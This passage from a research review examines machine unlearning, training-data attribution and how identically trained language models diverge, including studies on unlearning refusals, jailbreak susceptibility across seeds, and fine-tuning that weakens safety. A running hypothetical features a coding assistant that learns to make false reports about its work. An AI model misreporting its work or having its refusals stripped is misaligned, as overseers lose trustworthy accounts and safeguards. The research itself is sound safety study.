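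Some behaviours may have no such subset. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours for which removing a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful reference. This excludes edge detection, for example, which an image model can learn from almost any picture. Some unwanted habits of language models might be similar. An assistant could learn to flatter from ordinary politeness spread across millions of pages, and a model trained without those pages would differ in far more than flattery.

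### The case for a narrower word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for its original sense, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Their main reason is that a request to forget a behaviour, unlike a list of files to forget, depends on somebody's policy about what it covers. "Forget how to make bombs" might cover only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of chemistry. Someone must also decide whether a model told to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

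They also argue that a shared word leads researchers to borrow unsuitable tests. Researchers may promise to delete the influence of some data and then report only that the model no longer answers questions about it. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still keep the general skill it gained. A reference model retrained without the dataset would lack the skill unless the remaining data also taught it, so the company's model would have to lose the skill to match the reference.

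One objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model for this purpose. Yoon and colleagues answer that the cost does not change what "unlearning" means. They suggest naming a substitute, such as a checkpoint from before the data was added or a repeat of only the affected training stage, and saying what it approximates. Another objection is that the retrained model may be a poor target, since it may make up answers that the deleted data would have supplied. They accept this as a normal result of losing information. They say a developer who wants the model to decline instead has a policy goal and should say so. They are open to keeping "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers such as "data" or "behaviour", provided each qualifier specifies what counts as evidence.

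Changing the word doesn't help a company that wants to stop false reports and has no complete list of files. It can make a judgment about S_full and defend it, or it can drop the retrained reference and promise something else, such as a maximum false-report rate.

### Models with different histories

Even if the company has a complete list, it may own several assistants that learned from the same data in different orders, since developers usually train language models in stages. A common family of unlearning methods uses only the forget set and pushes the model away from it. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a simple case, such a method cannot bring all of these models to the same retrained reference.

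The case is linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs. The model has many more weights than it needs, so different weights can fit the data equally well. Training has two stages, and each one minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

Here θ is the list of weights, X holds the inputs, y holds the correct answers, and θ_prev is the list of weights from the previous stage. The double bars measure length. The second term is a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights near their previous values, and μ sets its strength. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and the other trains on B and then A. They end with different weights because each fits the dataset it saw last more closely.

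Both models then go through gradient ascent, which changes the weights in whatever direction most increases the error on the forget set. With k forget examples, inputs X_U, answers y_U and step size η, one step is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + (2η/k) X_Uᵀ (X_U θₜ₋₁ − y_U)

Let Δₜ be the difference between the two models' weights after t steps. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y_U, which leaves

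Δₜ = (I + M_U) Δₜ₋₁, and therefore Δₜ = (I + M_U)ᵗ Δ₀

where M_U = (2η/k) X_UᵀX_U and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each step multiplies the gap by more than 1 in the directions that the forget set's inputs span and leaves it alone in all others.

The predictions move apart as well. Yu and colleagues show that after some number of steps, the average squared distance between the two models' predictions on a generic test set is at least

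c × (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where c and ρ are positive constants. ρ reflects how strongly M_U stretches the initial gap. If the growth factor 1 + ρ is 1.1, the bound grows about 117-fold in 25 steps, since 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117. If both models were within a distance r of the same retrained reference, they would be within 2r of each other. Once the gap is wider than that, at least one of them has missed the reference.

The equation for Δₜ holds whatever caused the initial gap. Training order is one cause, but two runs of the same recipe with different seeds would also diverge if they initially differed in those directions. But the result depends heavily on the direction of the update. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the error on its examples, which turns the plus sign into a minus. With small steps, the gap then shrinks in the directions that the examples cover. A factor of 0.9 per step would reduce it to about 7%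 of its initial size after 25 steps. In this simple model, the company's honesty examples would therefore make its assistants more alike on similar prompts, but would not reduce any differences in directions that the examples do not cover.

### How far the theorem reaches

Yu and colleagues exclude methods that also use the retained data, training processes designed in advance to allow deletion, and certified procedures that make stronger assumptions. They summarise their result by saying that when training has several stages, a method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, ignoring the model's history, and matching a retrained model.

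The theorem also assumes one reference for both models. A developer could instead retrain once per order, leaving out the forget set each time, and compare each model with its own reference. Two different models could then both match their references, but only for a limited number of steps. The distance between the references is fixed while the distance between the models keeps growing, so at least one model must eventually diverge from its own reference. In practice, developers stop early because long gradient ascent ruins a model, so the first few steps matter more than the eventual divergence.

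Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen language models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets stayed in the same order. They then tried to make each model unlearn the refusals, which amounts to breaking its safety training, to study how the model's history affects the result. They used gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO, all of which need only the forget set.

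The table gives the results for gradient ascent. A higher score means a larger fall in the log-probability of refusals.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

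The two largest models have low scores partly because Yu and colleagues used a smaller step size for them. Within each column, the models saw the same data and went through the same unlearning procedure, yet their scores differ many times over. Models that had just learned the refusals forgot them most slowly in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent even made refusals slightly more likely. Side effects also varied by training order, with the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differing by more than 20 percentage points. Some pairs of Llama models gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning and still diverged, so testing them beforehand would not have revealed the difference.

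In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model with 3 billion parameters two differently worded unsafe answers and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, in all six possible orders. They then made each of the six models unlearn one of the unsafe answers. Only that wording became unlikely in four models, while in the other two, both unsafe answers became less likely than the refusal. A developer who tested only the targeted wording would have reported success in all six.

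Yu and colleagues fine-tuned one model per order, so part of each difference could be ordinary variation between runs. The slow forgetting of recent material recurs too regularly for such variation to explain it fully. They did not investigate which order brings a model closest to a retrained one. Their experiments show that a model's history affects what unlearning does to it, but they don't show how far any of the models was from a suitable reference.

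### Replaying one recorded run

A developer who wants a reference for one particular history can reproduce the original run. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, points out that "trained without these examples" can mean either applying the same algorithm to a smaller dataset or repeating the same historical run with the examples neutralised. To repeat the run, the developer must have recorded the order of the examples, the seeds, the learning rates and the point at which each update happened. The replay keeps all of these but replaces each deleted example with a dummy text that has zero weight.

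How examples are removed affects the retrained model even when the retained data are identical. On Pythia 160M, a small open language model, Abdullah X compared three ways of continuing training with the same examples left out. One replaced them with dummies, one dropped them from their batches, and one packed the remaining examples into new batches. The three gave different weights in every case tested. Only the version with dummies reproduced the chosen reference bit for bit. The same held for a model with 2.8 billion parameters after a random 5% of its examples were deleted.

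This makes the reference definite, but only if the developer recorded the original run. The tests used a single graphics chip. The method also saves little time when the deleted examples are scattered through the run. If 20 of them fall at random points, the developer must replay about 95% of the run on average, starting just before the earliest one.

Replay becomes less natural when a model helps to produce its own training data, as in reinforcement learning. Suppose the coding assistant makes a false report early in training and receives a reward for it. It then makes more false reports, and training rewards some of those as well. A replay without the first reward would still train on the later false reports, even though they might never have happened without it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes this kind of replay from a counterfactual in which the altered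 model goes on to collect new data. In one of the paper's examples, a simple learner repeatedly chooses between two options, and removing an observation's effect lowers the final result under one of these definitions but raises it under the other.

Rege also proves that knowing exactly how the model would respond to every fixed sequence of later data is not, in general, enough to work out what would happen if the model collected new data. Logged data can be enough when the model affects later data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the original run had some chance of making every choice that the altered model would make. An assistant that writes programs and talks to users over a long session may not meet these conditions. A claim to have removed behaviour learned through reinforcement learning should therefore state whether the reference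 reuses the old episodes or generates new ones.

### This model or the recipe

Researchers in training data attribution, who try to predict how a model would change if its data changed, also have to decide how to handle random variation between training runs. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared the effect of a single training image with this variation. They trained small image classifiers many times, with and without each image, on datasets of 150 and 500 images. The effect was often smaller than the variation between runs. It stood out more when all runs started from the same initial weights and only the order of the examples varied.

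Attribution methods therefore have a limit that no improvement can overcome, at least if they aim to predict one new run. Let f be the result of training on the changed data, which varies from run to run, and let g be a method's prediction of it. Then

E[(g − f)²] = (g − E[f])² + Var(f)

where E is the average over runs and Var is the variance. The best possible prediction is the mean, which makes the first term zero and leaves the variance untouched. The company's ten retrained assistants, for instance, had a mean false-report rate of 6.8%. Someone who predicts 6.8% for each of them will typically be wrong by 11.6 points, because two are at 30% and eight at 1%.

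Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid this limit in *MAGIC* by asking how one specific model would have behaved if its data had been different and everything else in its training had stayed the same. They fix the initial weights, the order of the data and all other random choices, so the variance is zero and a perfect answer is possible. This takes more than reusing the seed, since reruns from the same seed can still diverge. Their method, also called MAGIC, works backwards through training to calculate how the final result would change if each example counted slightly less. It then extrapolates linearly to estimate the effect of removing the example entirely.

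To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted a random 1% of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared the actual losses with their predictions. For an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were less accurate when they deleted as much as 20% of the data, because a straight-line approximation is less accurate for large changes. A company that removes every example of a habit makes a targeted deletion rather than a random one, and its effect on behaviour may be harder to predict.

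MAGIC can be used to determine how training data affected a single checkpoint, such as whether certain conversations made the released assistant dishonest. Averaging its results over many seeds would also show the data's average effect under the training recipe. But someone who knows only the average effect cannot tell what happened in any particular run.

### Data that change only the spread

Even for the training recipe, an average can miss the effect. Suppose ten assistants trained with a set of conversations all make false reports on 10% of prompts. Of ten others trained without it, five make false reports on 2% of prompts and five on 18%. The mean is 10% in both groups, even though half of the assistants trained without the conversations make false reports nearly twice as often as any trained with them.

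*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining a training example's influence as the difference between the whole distributions of results with and without it. The paper offers several ways to express this difference, including the changes in mean and variance. For the ten assistants, the mean does not change, but the variance rises from 0 to 64 squared percentage points. Another measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far results have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 8 points here because every result has to move 8 points.

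They found cases of this in small models. In a regression problem with a single input, removing one data point moved the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing a different point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. With handwritten digits, they used their method to choose training images whose removal would reduce the variance while hardly changing the mean, and retraining without those images had that effect. A developer could use this method to make a recipe more repeatable, which would strengthen a claim about the recipe even if the average behaviour stayed the same.

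Comparing distributions can also miss changes that comparing individual runs would reveal. Suppose that with the conversations, seeds 1 to 5 give bad assistants and seeds 6 to 10 give clean ones, and that without them the results are reversed. The two distributions are identical, so by the distributional definition there is nothing to remove. But the owner of the assistant from seed 3 would have had a clean one without the conversations.

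### Counterfactuals that depend on chance

Whether that owner's complaint is valid depends on what a counterfactual means when chance is involved. The usual causal models assume every counterfactual question has a single answer. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026), a paper on what causal studies estimate, describes newer frameworks that allow the answer to be a probability distribution. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, calling any single retrained model "one realization of retraining, not a unique counterfactual".

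Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show that the choice can change a decision. A player can take a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. Switching is plainly better. But suppose the player follows a version of "first, do no harm" in which a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved by it. If each gun has a fixed but unknown outcome for this player, independent of the other's, switching saves a life with probability 6/42 and costs one with probability 5/42. Its value is

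0.5 × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = −1/21

so the rule says to keep the more dangerous gun. If the outcomes are matters of chance, the player compares the survival probabilities first and applies the rule afterwards. The value of switching is then 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, and the rule recommends the safer gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil think that whether to treat an outcome as random depends on the case. In their second case, which has the same numbers, two snakebite antidotes each fail in people with a particular genetic condition. Switching antidotes would kill identifiable people whom the old one would have saved, so a doctor might reasonably hesitate. In a third case, a company loses every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, or, if it intervenes, by 7. Each customer's outcome is fixed, but nothing relevant distinguishes the customers it loses from those it keeps, so they think it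 could make sense to treat the outcome as random.

A training seed may determine the outcome of a run but, much like a Social Security number, it has no property that a developer could recognise beforehand or would want to protect. In the company's experiment, 50% of the original runs were bad, compared with 20% of those retrained without the dishonest conversations. Based on these figures alone, deleting the conversations could turn anywhere from 0% to 20% of seeds from clean to bad, depending on how the runs pair up. If the pairing is arbitrary, that share means little, and the company can report just the fall from 50% to 20%.

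The pretrained base model is more like the genetic condition. The company will fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, so if a treatment works on one base model and fails on another, the company will want to know which one it works on. Gelman and Mikhaeil's last example combines the two kinds of variation, in that some patients have migraines that never respond to a treatment, while others have headaches that respond with a certain probability. For a language model, this suggests holding the base model fixed and averaging over the seeds used in later training. The answer for a released assistant would then be a probability, such as an 80% chance that it would have been clean without the dishonest conversations.

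## How far identically trained models diverge

Holding the base model fixed matters only if base models from the same recipe differ in ways that later training does not erase. Researchers can measure this by running a recipe several times and comparing the resulting models on the same prompts. They have mostly done this with small models because of the cost.

### Early results from BERT and Pythia

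In an early comparison, D'Amour and colleagues took five versions of BERT, a Google language model, that differed only in their pretraining seed, and fine-tuned each one 20 times with different seeds. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 fine-tuned models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their scores varied much more on stress tests, in which shortcuts that work on the training data fail. One such shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another if they have many words in common. A model's standard score poorly predicted most of its stress-test scores.

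The models also varied in their gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a model's gender assumptions about occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, even though accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a stress-test result describes one checkpoint, and that claims about an architecture or a learning algorithm require testing models trained from several seeds.

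In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of open models that write text, unlike BERT, which fills gaps in it. They compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each with different initial weights and a different data order. Pretraining was largely stable. At a given size, the runs reached similar accuracy, represented grammar and meaning similarly, and went through the same phases of learning at about the same time.

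Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were exceptions. Their training loss suddenly jumped, and the finished models scored unusually badly. Statistics computed from the weights departed from the normal pattern long before the scores fell. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict a run's final accuracy until it had completed at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much compute by stopping it.

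Despite their similar accuracy scores, the models also often disagreed about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.5 between models trained with different seeds. On questions with four equally popular options, this would mean choosing the same answer 62.5% of the time. Such small models get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing.

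### 150 models with the same safety training

None of these models had learned to refuse harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether two pretraining runs on the same data, followed by the same safety training, produce models that fail to refuse the same prompts. (A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals.)

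Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on 25 data recipes, which are pretraining datasets that differ in source, filtering and the removal of duplicates. For each recipe, the collection includes three models with 1 billion parameters, each pretrained from a different seed. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, and an automated judge labelled every answer as a refusal or a non-refusal.

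Each model therefore has a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt. Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two lists for every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly across prompts, and 0 means one model's rates don't help predict the other's.

Sampling noise lowers these correlations. If a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time, its measured rate over 20 answers will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would then have somewhat different lists. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

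corrected r = r / √(ρₐ × ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation between models a and b, and ρₐ and ρ_b are their reliabilities, which measure how well each model's list would correlate with a second list from the same model. To estimate a reliability, Chang and colleagues split a model's 20 answers per prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the two resulting lists. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full 20 answers is

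ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

The formula raises the value because 20 answers are less noisy than ten. In one group of 12 models, the reliabilities were between 0.935 and 0.953. The measured correlation was 0.930 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.767 between models from different runs. Dividing by a typical reliability of 0.945 raises these to 0.984 and about 0.81.

Chang and colleagues also checked the correction directly by post-training the same 12 models again with the same seeds, changing only how the software divided the work among chips. After correction, the correlation between each model and its copy averaged 0.9999, as expected if the two behave alike and the formula removes the noise.

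The table gives the results for all 150 models. The third column covers prompts that one model fails to refuse at least 90% of the time and shows how often the other model does the same. The last column is the second model's non-refusal rate divided by the first model's, measured on the tenth of prompts that the first model refuses least.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Near-certain failures that carry over | Relative non-refusal rate on the first model's worst prompts |
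|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.994 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.919 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one model's list that another's accounts for, which is 97% if the two models come from the same pretraining run, 66% if they share only a data recipe, and 61% if they share neither. The order was the same in all 25 data recipes.

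The rates are distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the closest match among the models with the other post-training seed. They found the right run every time using all the prompts, and 98% of the time using just 50 randomly chosen ones. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder, and they managed it for only 24 of 50 models even with all the prompts.

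Models from different runs still have a lot in common. On the prompts that one model refuses least, a model from another run fails to refuse 93% as often as the first does. The kind of prompt that models refuse least is less consistent. Chang and colleagues sorted 1,212 of the prompts into 91 groups by their wording and identified the group that each model refused least. This group was the same in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs.

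Runs agree partly because some requests and wordings are harder than others for every model. When Chang and colleagues subtracted these average effects from the results on the 1,212 prompts, the difference in agreement between models that share a pretraining run and models that don't grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Pretraining runs therefore differ mainly in how they handle particular combinations of request and wording.

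The result also held when the experiment changed. On one data recipe, the gap was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters and 0.211 for models with 300 million. It was almost unchanged when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with ones from different public sources. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one. Before any correction for noise, their labels gave a gap of 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the automated judge on the same answers. The 95% interval for the human figure was wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but excluded zero.

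### Repeating a run from its own seed

A DataDecide pretraining seed fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues tested whether it also fixes which prompts a model refuses by pretraining one of the base models twice more from its original seed. The initial weights matched the original's exactly, and only hardware, software and rounding differences between parallel calculations could still vary. They then post-trained each rerun with four seeds.

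Models from different runs of this one seed correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same data recipe, models from a single pretraining run correlated at 0.985 and models from different seeds at 0.814, so fixing the seed closed only about 18% of that gap. Different hardware was not the main reason the runs diverged, because the two reruns used the same type of chip and still correlated with each other at only 0.851.

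Chang and colleagues started three shorter runs from the same seed, and most of the weights already differed very slightly after the first step. Over a full run the differences accumulated, until the first rerun was 94% as far from the original as two models with different seeds are from each other. Both reruns still ended with a loss and benchmark scores within the normal range for their data recipe.

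Chang and colleagues also trained two models that each shared either the initial weights or the data order with an existing run, but not both. The correlation was 0.822 in each case, compared with 0.823 when neither was shared. Post-trained models are thus alike because they share a trained base model, including every small accident of its training. Even the end of pretraining can matter. In work that Chang and colleagues cite, models that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining data refused differently after identical post-training.

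These reruns all use one seed, so the small advantage of sharing it may not generalise. On harmless prompts, models from different runs of the same seed were slightly less alike than models from different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). Reusing the seed did not reproduce the original model in either case. Replaying a released model's training without certain data therefore requires deterministic computation as well as the original seed, and Chang and colleagues did not enable the settings for it.

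### Which prompts fail and how often

Correlations compare which prompts the models refuse, not how often they refuse overall. If one model's non-refusal rate is 5 percentage points higher than another's on every prompt, the two models' rates still correlate at 1. Chang and colleagues saw something close to this in a side experiment where they changed only the seed of the last post-training stage of OLMo 2, another model with 1 billion parameters. Overall refusal rates on one set of adversarial prompts ranged from 46.6% to 52.9%, but the corrected correlation with the original model stayed at 0.98 or higher.

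The data recipe matters much more for the average non-refusal rate than for the pattern across prompts. Chang and colleagues divided the variation in that average among three sources:

| Source of variation | Share of variation in the average rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are wide enough that the pretraining run could matter more than the data. Together, the two sources of chance account for about half of the variation. The post-training seed hardly affects which prompts a model refuses, but it accounts for almost a fifth of the differences in how often models refuse.

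A researcher who trains one model with each of two data recipes can easily rank the recipes wrongly. When Chang and colleagues compared every pair of recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons gave the opposite order from the averages of all six models per recipe. A single model's average rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. Averaging three pretraining runs reduced this error to 1.99 points. Each six-model average covers only three pretraining runs, so some of the reversals may reflect errors in the averages themselves.

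For the coding assistant, predicting that the false-report rate will stay near 30% after retraining is therefore separate from predicting that the same 300 prompts will fail. If false reports behaved like refusals, a new pretraining run would change both the rate and which prompts fail, while a new post-training seed would mostly change the rate.

The absolute rates in this study are less certain than the comparisons. The judge labelled 52.8% of answers to the adversarial prompts as non-refusals, but Chang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the judge had missed many refusals. Correcting for this lowers the figure to 27.8%. The shares in the table use corrected rates, but the 23.4% and the errors in percentage points use the judge's original labels.

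### Random variation within one model

The word "seed" can also refer to the random choices a trained model makes when it writes. At each step a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely words. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely word.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much a model's answers vary when its weights stay fixed, using four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests under 20 settings (four temperatures with five sampling seeds each). Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label, depending on the model.

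A prompt counts as inconsistent even if only one of its 20 answers received a different label. Many of the changes were between refusals and partial answers. Counting partial answers as refusals reduced the average share of inconsistent prompts from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance reduced it to 17.8%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent category, probably because it is unclear whether a model should refuse them.

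At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label across the five seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at the highest temperature. One cause is rounding on the graphics chips, which can occasionally change which word the model ranks as most likely. Another is the judge. For one model, Larsen found 154 prompts whose five answers were identical to the last character, and the judge labelled nine of these sets inconsistently.

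A developer can measure one model more accurately by collecting more answers, which reduces the sampling error. For one of the models, a single answer matched the majority label over all 20 settings 92.5% of the time, and the majority of ten answers matched it 97.8% of the time. More answers would not reduce the differences between Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs, because their correction has already removed the sampling noise.

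### New seeds in fine-tuning

Experiments often vary sampling and training together. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of ordinary instructions that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five seeds and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

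Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, so the finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals did not depend on the seed, but the size of the increase did. In the most extreme case, after four passes through one of the datasets, the smaller model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

Some of this difference may come from sampling. At the higher of the two temperatures Fraser and colleagues used, randomness in generating answers adds to the randomness in training. With one answer to each of 440 requests, sampling alone would give a standard error of up to about 2 percentage points, and the widest range among many comparisons will tend to be partly due to chance. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single fine-tuned model five times, its score also varied, generally by more than that of the model they had started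 from. The five models still differed at temperature zero, where the researchers attribute the remaining variation to the training seed.

Changing the random seed can affect one of a model's behaviours more than another. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, using three recipes and two seeds for each. At matching points in training, the rate of unsafe answers differed between seeds by at most 2.3 percentage points, while the rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8.0 points. Two seeds give only a rough idea of the spread, but these results suggest that developers should not assume that two behaviours vary equally.

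Retraining a model with a different random seed can change its score almost as much as changing the recipe. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 151 million parameters. Three seeds of one recipe scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, while the last 14 checkpoints, which included every recipe tried, scored between 75 and 82. On a test about the model's identity, the same three seeds failed 30, 46 and 59 times. Some changes to the data had effects that were clear despite the variation between seeds. Adding a missing class of examples raised correct refusals of one type of request from 34 to all 64 of the test cases, and this result held across seeds.

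Differences between fine-tuning seeds may also not show up on data similar to the training data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition system, built around a 2-billion-parameter language model, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six seeds and the same starting weights. On other audiobook recordings, the best and worst seeds differed by only 0.04 percentage points in the share of words they got wrong. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, the gap between best and worst was 8.57 points. Choosing the seed with the lowest error on audiobooks, the usual test, would have meant choosing the one with the highest error on Common Voice.

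The starting weights were the same, so the seed could affect only dropout and the order of the recordings. With dropout disabled, most of the variation remained. Overall error can change a great deal while the ranking of inputs by difficulty stays almost the same, so this result is consistent with the high correlations that Chang and colleagues found between post-training seeds.

Ginjala and colleagues mainly studied whether the system served some groups of speakers worse than others. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error, the error varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. The usual 95% interval for one model, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. In a separate comparison of accents, enlarging the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the interval nine times narrower but left the variation between seeds almost unchanged.

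Better training data did more to reduce the variation between seeds. Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the system compresses audio. With 460 hours of recordings, the seed caused more variation than compression on 23 of 30 fairness measures. With 960 hours from a wider range of recordings, it did so on only 6. More data alone does not seem to explain the improvement, because going from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings had increased the variation between seeds. Going through the same data three times instead of once did not reduce it either.

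### Larger models and other behaviours

The refusal study uses models of at most 1 billion parameters because it needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Each rerun took about 745 chip-hours on H200 graphics chips. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, with each run taking about 15,000 chip-hours on an older type of chip. Leading models have far more than 7 billion parameters.

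These results don't show whether the differences shrink as models get larger. Chang and colleagues tested one data recipe at three sizes, and the gap was somewhat smaller at 1 billion parameters than at 150 or 300 million, but that is too little evidence to project to much larger models. Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter language model and found a range of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. But they used three seeds rather than six, and fewer runs tend to give a narrower range, so the smaller figure may not be due to size.

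The models also come from few families. Chang and colleagues used one architecture and one post-training method, and stopped before reinforcement learning. Commercial systems can add safeguards that open models lack. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, harmfulness fell instead of rising, which they take as a sign that OpenAI had built protections into the service.

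Findings about refusal may not hold for other behaviours either. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research on BERT in which changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement on ordinary language tasks than changing the pretraining seed did. The fine-tuning seed could therefore matter more for a habit such as making false reports than it does for which prompts a model refuses.

Researchers have little evidence on how far identically trained models diverge because they still often train each model only once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), for example, measures how fine-tuning on 13 datasets changes deception and other unwanted behaviour in eight open models, using one fine-tuning seed for each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset.

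## Fine-tuning experiments repeated over several runs

Repeating a training recipe shows how much its models differ by chance. To measure an intervention's effect, researchers also have to apply it to several runs and compare the treated models with untreated ones. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy for gender bias in BERT this way. They pretrained BERT 25 times, changing the initial weights and data order each time. One run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, so few groups could do the same with a much larger model.

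### A bias remedy on 25 pretraining runs

The remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, uses a program to add copies of training sentences with the gendered pronouns swapped. If the data contain "The nurse said she was tired", the program might add "The nurse said he was tired". This is meant to weaken the link between pronouns and occupations.

Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, had already tried this remedy on a large version of BERT. One of their tests uses sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, one of whom has a stated occupation. The bias score is the correlation between a model's gender assumptions about occupations and the share of women in them, similar to the one D'Amour and colleagues measured. A model without such assumptions would score close to 0. The remedy lowered the score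 on this test from 0.37 to 0.25. On a test of sentence similarity the score fell from 0.56 to 0.06, but on real biographies it did not fall (0.29 before, 0.32 after).

Webster and colleagues averaged each of these scores over five restarts of the last training stage, in which the model learns the test task. All five started from the same pretrained model, so they cannot show whether the remedy would work on another pretrained model.

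Sellam and colleagues applied the remedy in two ways. They pretrained each of their 25 existing models for another 50,000 steps on the altered data, and they pretrained 25 new models on the altered data from the start. They then trained five pronoun classifiers with different seeds on top of every pretrained model and scored them on 60 occupations.

### Pairing models and resampling runs

Each of the 25 models that received extra training has an untreated counterpart, the checkpoint it started from, which makes this what Sellam and colleagues call a paired design. The models trained from scratch have no such counterpart, so comparisons between them and the other models are unpaired.

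Pairing matters because it can make an effect easier to detect. Let θ be the average score over all seeds without the intervention, θ′ the average with it, and δ = θ′ − θ the effect. A hat marks an estimate from a limited number of runs. The uncertainty of the estimated effect is

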